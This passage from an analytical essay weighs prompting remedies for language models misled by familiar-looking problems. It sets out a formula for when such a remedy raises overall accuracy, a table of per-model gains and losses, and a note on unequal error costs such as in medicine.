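The difficulty with all these remedies is that the recalled knowledge that misleads a model in one case leads it to the right answer in most others. A short distance is usually a reason to walk, and a problem that looks like a familiar one usually has the familiar solution. A remedy that makes the model rely less on what it recalls will help with the exceptions but cause errors elsewhere.

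A prompt can remove every override error and still make a model's advice worse. Suppose walking is the right choice for 95 out of 100 short errands. A model that always recommends walking gets 95 right. If a prompt makes it recommend driving for all five exceptions but also for 10% of the other errands, it gets 5 + 85.5 = 90.5 right on average.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of questions that are exceptions, $g$ the gain in accuracy on them and $h$ the loss on ordinary questions. The remedy raises overall accuracy only if $qg > (1-q)h$, which means

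$$q > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

Yan and colleagues' results for the instruction to read text problems literally give an idea of where this threshold lies.

| Model | Gain on altered problems | Loss on originals | Share of altered problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 11.1 points | none | any |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.6 points | 1.9 points | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.6 points | 4.9 points | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1 points | 11.9 points | 66% |
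| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 11.0 points | 37.5 points | 77% |
| Average of 25 settings | 5.1 points | 3.2 points | 39% |

(The Claude and Gemini rows are for the models without extended reasoning.)

For the average model, the instruction would help more than it hurts only if about two in five problems were altered versions of familiar ones, and few users ask questions like that. The instruction makes more sense for someone who knows that a problem is unusual and can say so. Similarly, a user who mentions that the car has to be at the car wash removes most of the difficulty. But people who already know which detail decides the case are the least likely to need the model's help with it.

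With o1, the instruction helped on altered problems without hurting performance on the originals, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. DeepSeek R1's small gain on CORE-100 is another example. In both cases, the model seems to have become better at distinguishing exceptions from ordinary cases, rather than just relying less on recall.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when some mistakes do much more harm than others. With the average gain and loss in the table, and altered problems making up 5% of the total, the instruction would be worthwhile only if a mistake on an altered problem did at least 12 times as much harm as one on an ordinary problem. That seems unlikely for school arithmetic, but it could easily be true in medicine, where a missed embolism can kill the patient and a needless scan mostly wastes time and money.
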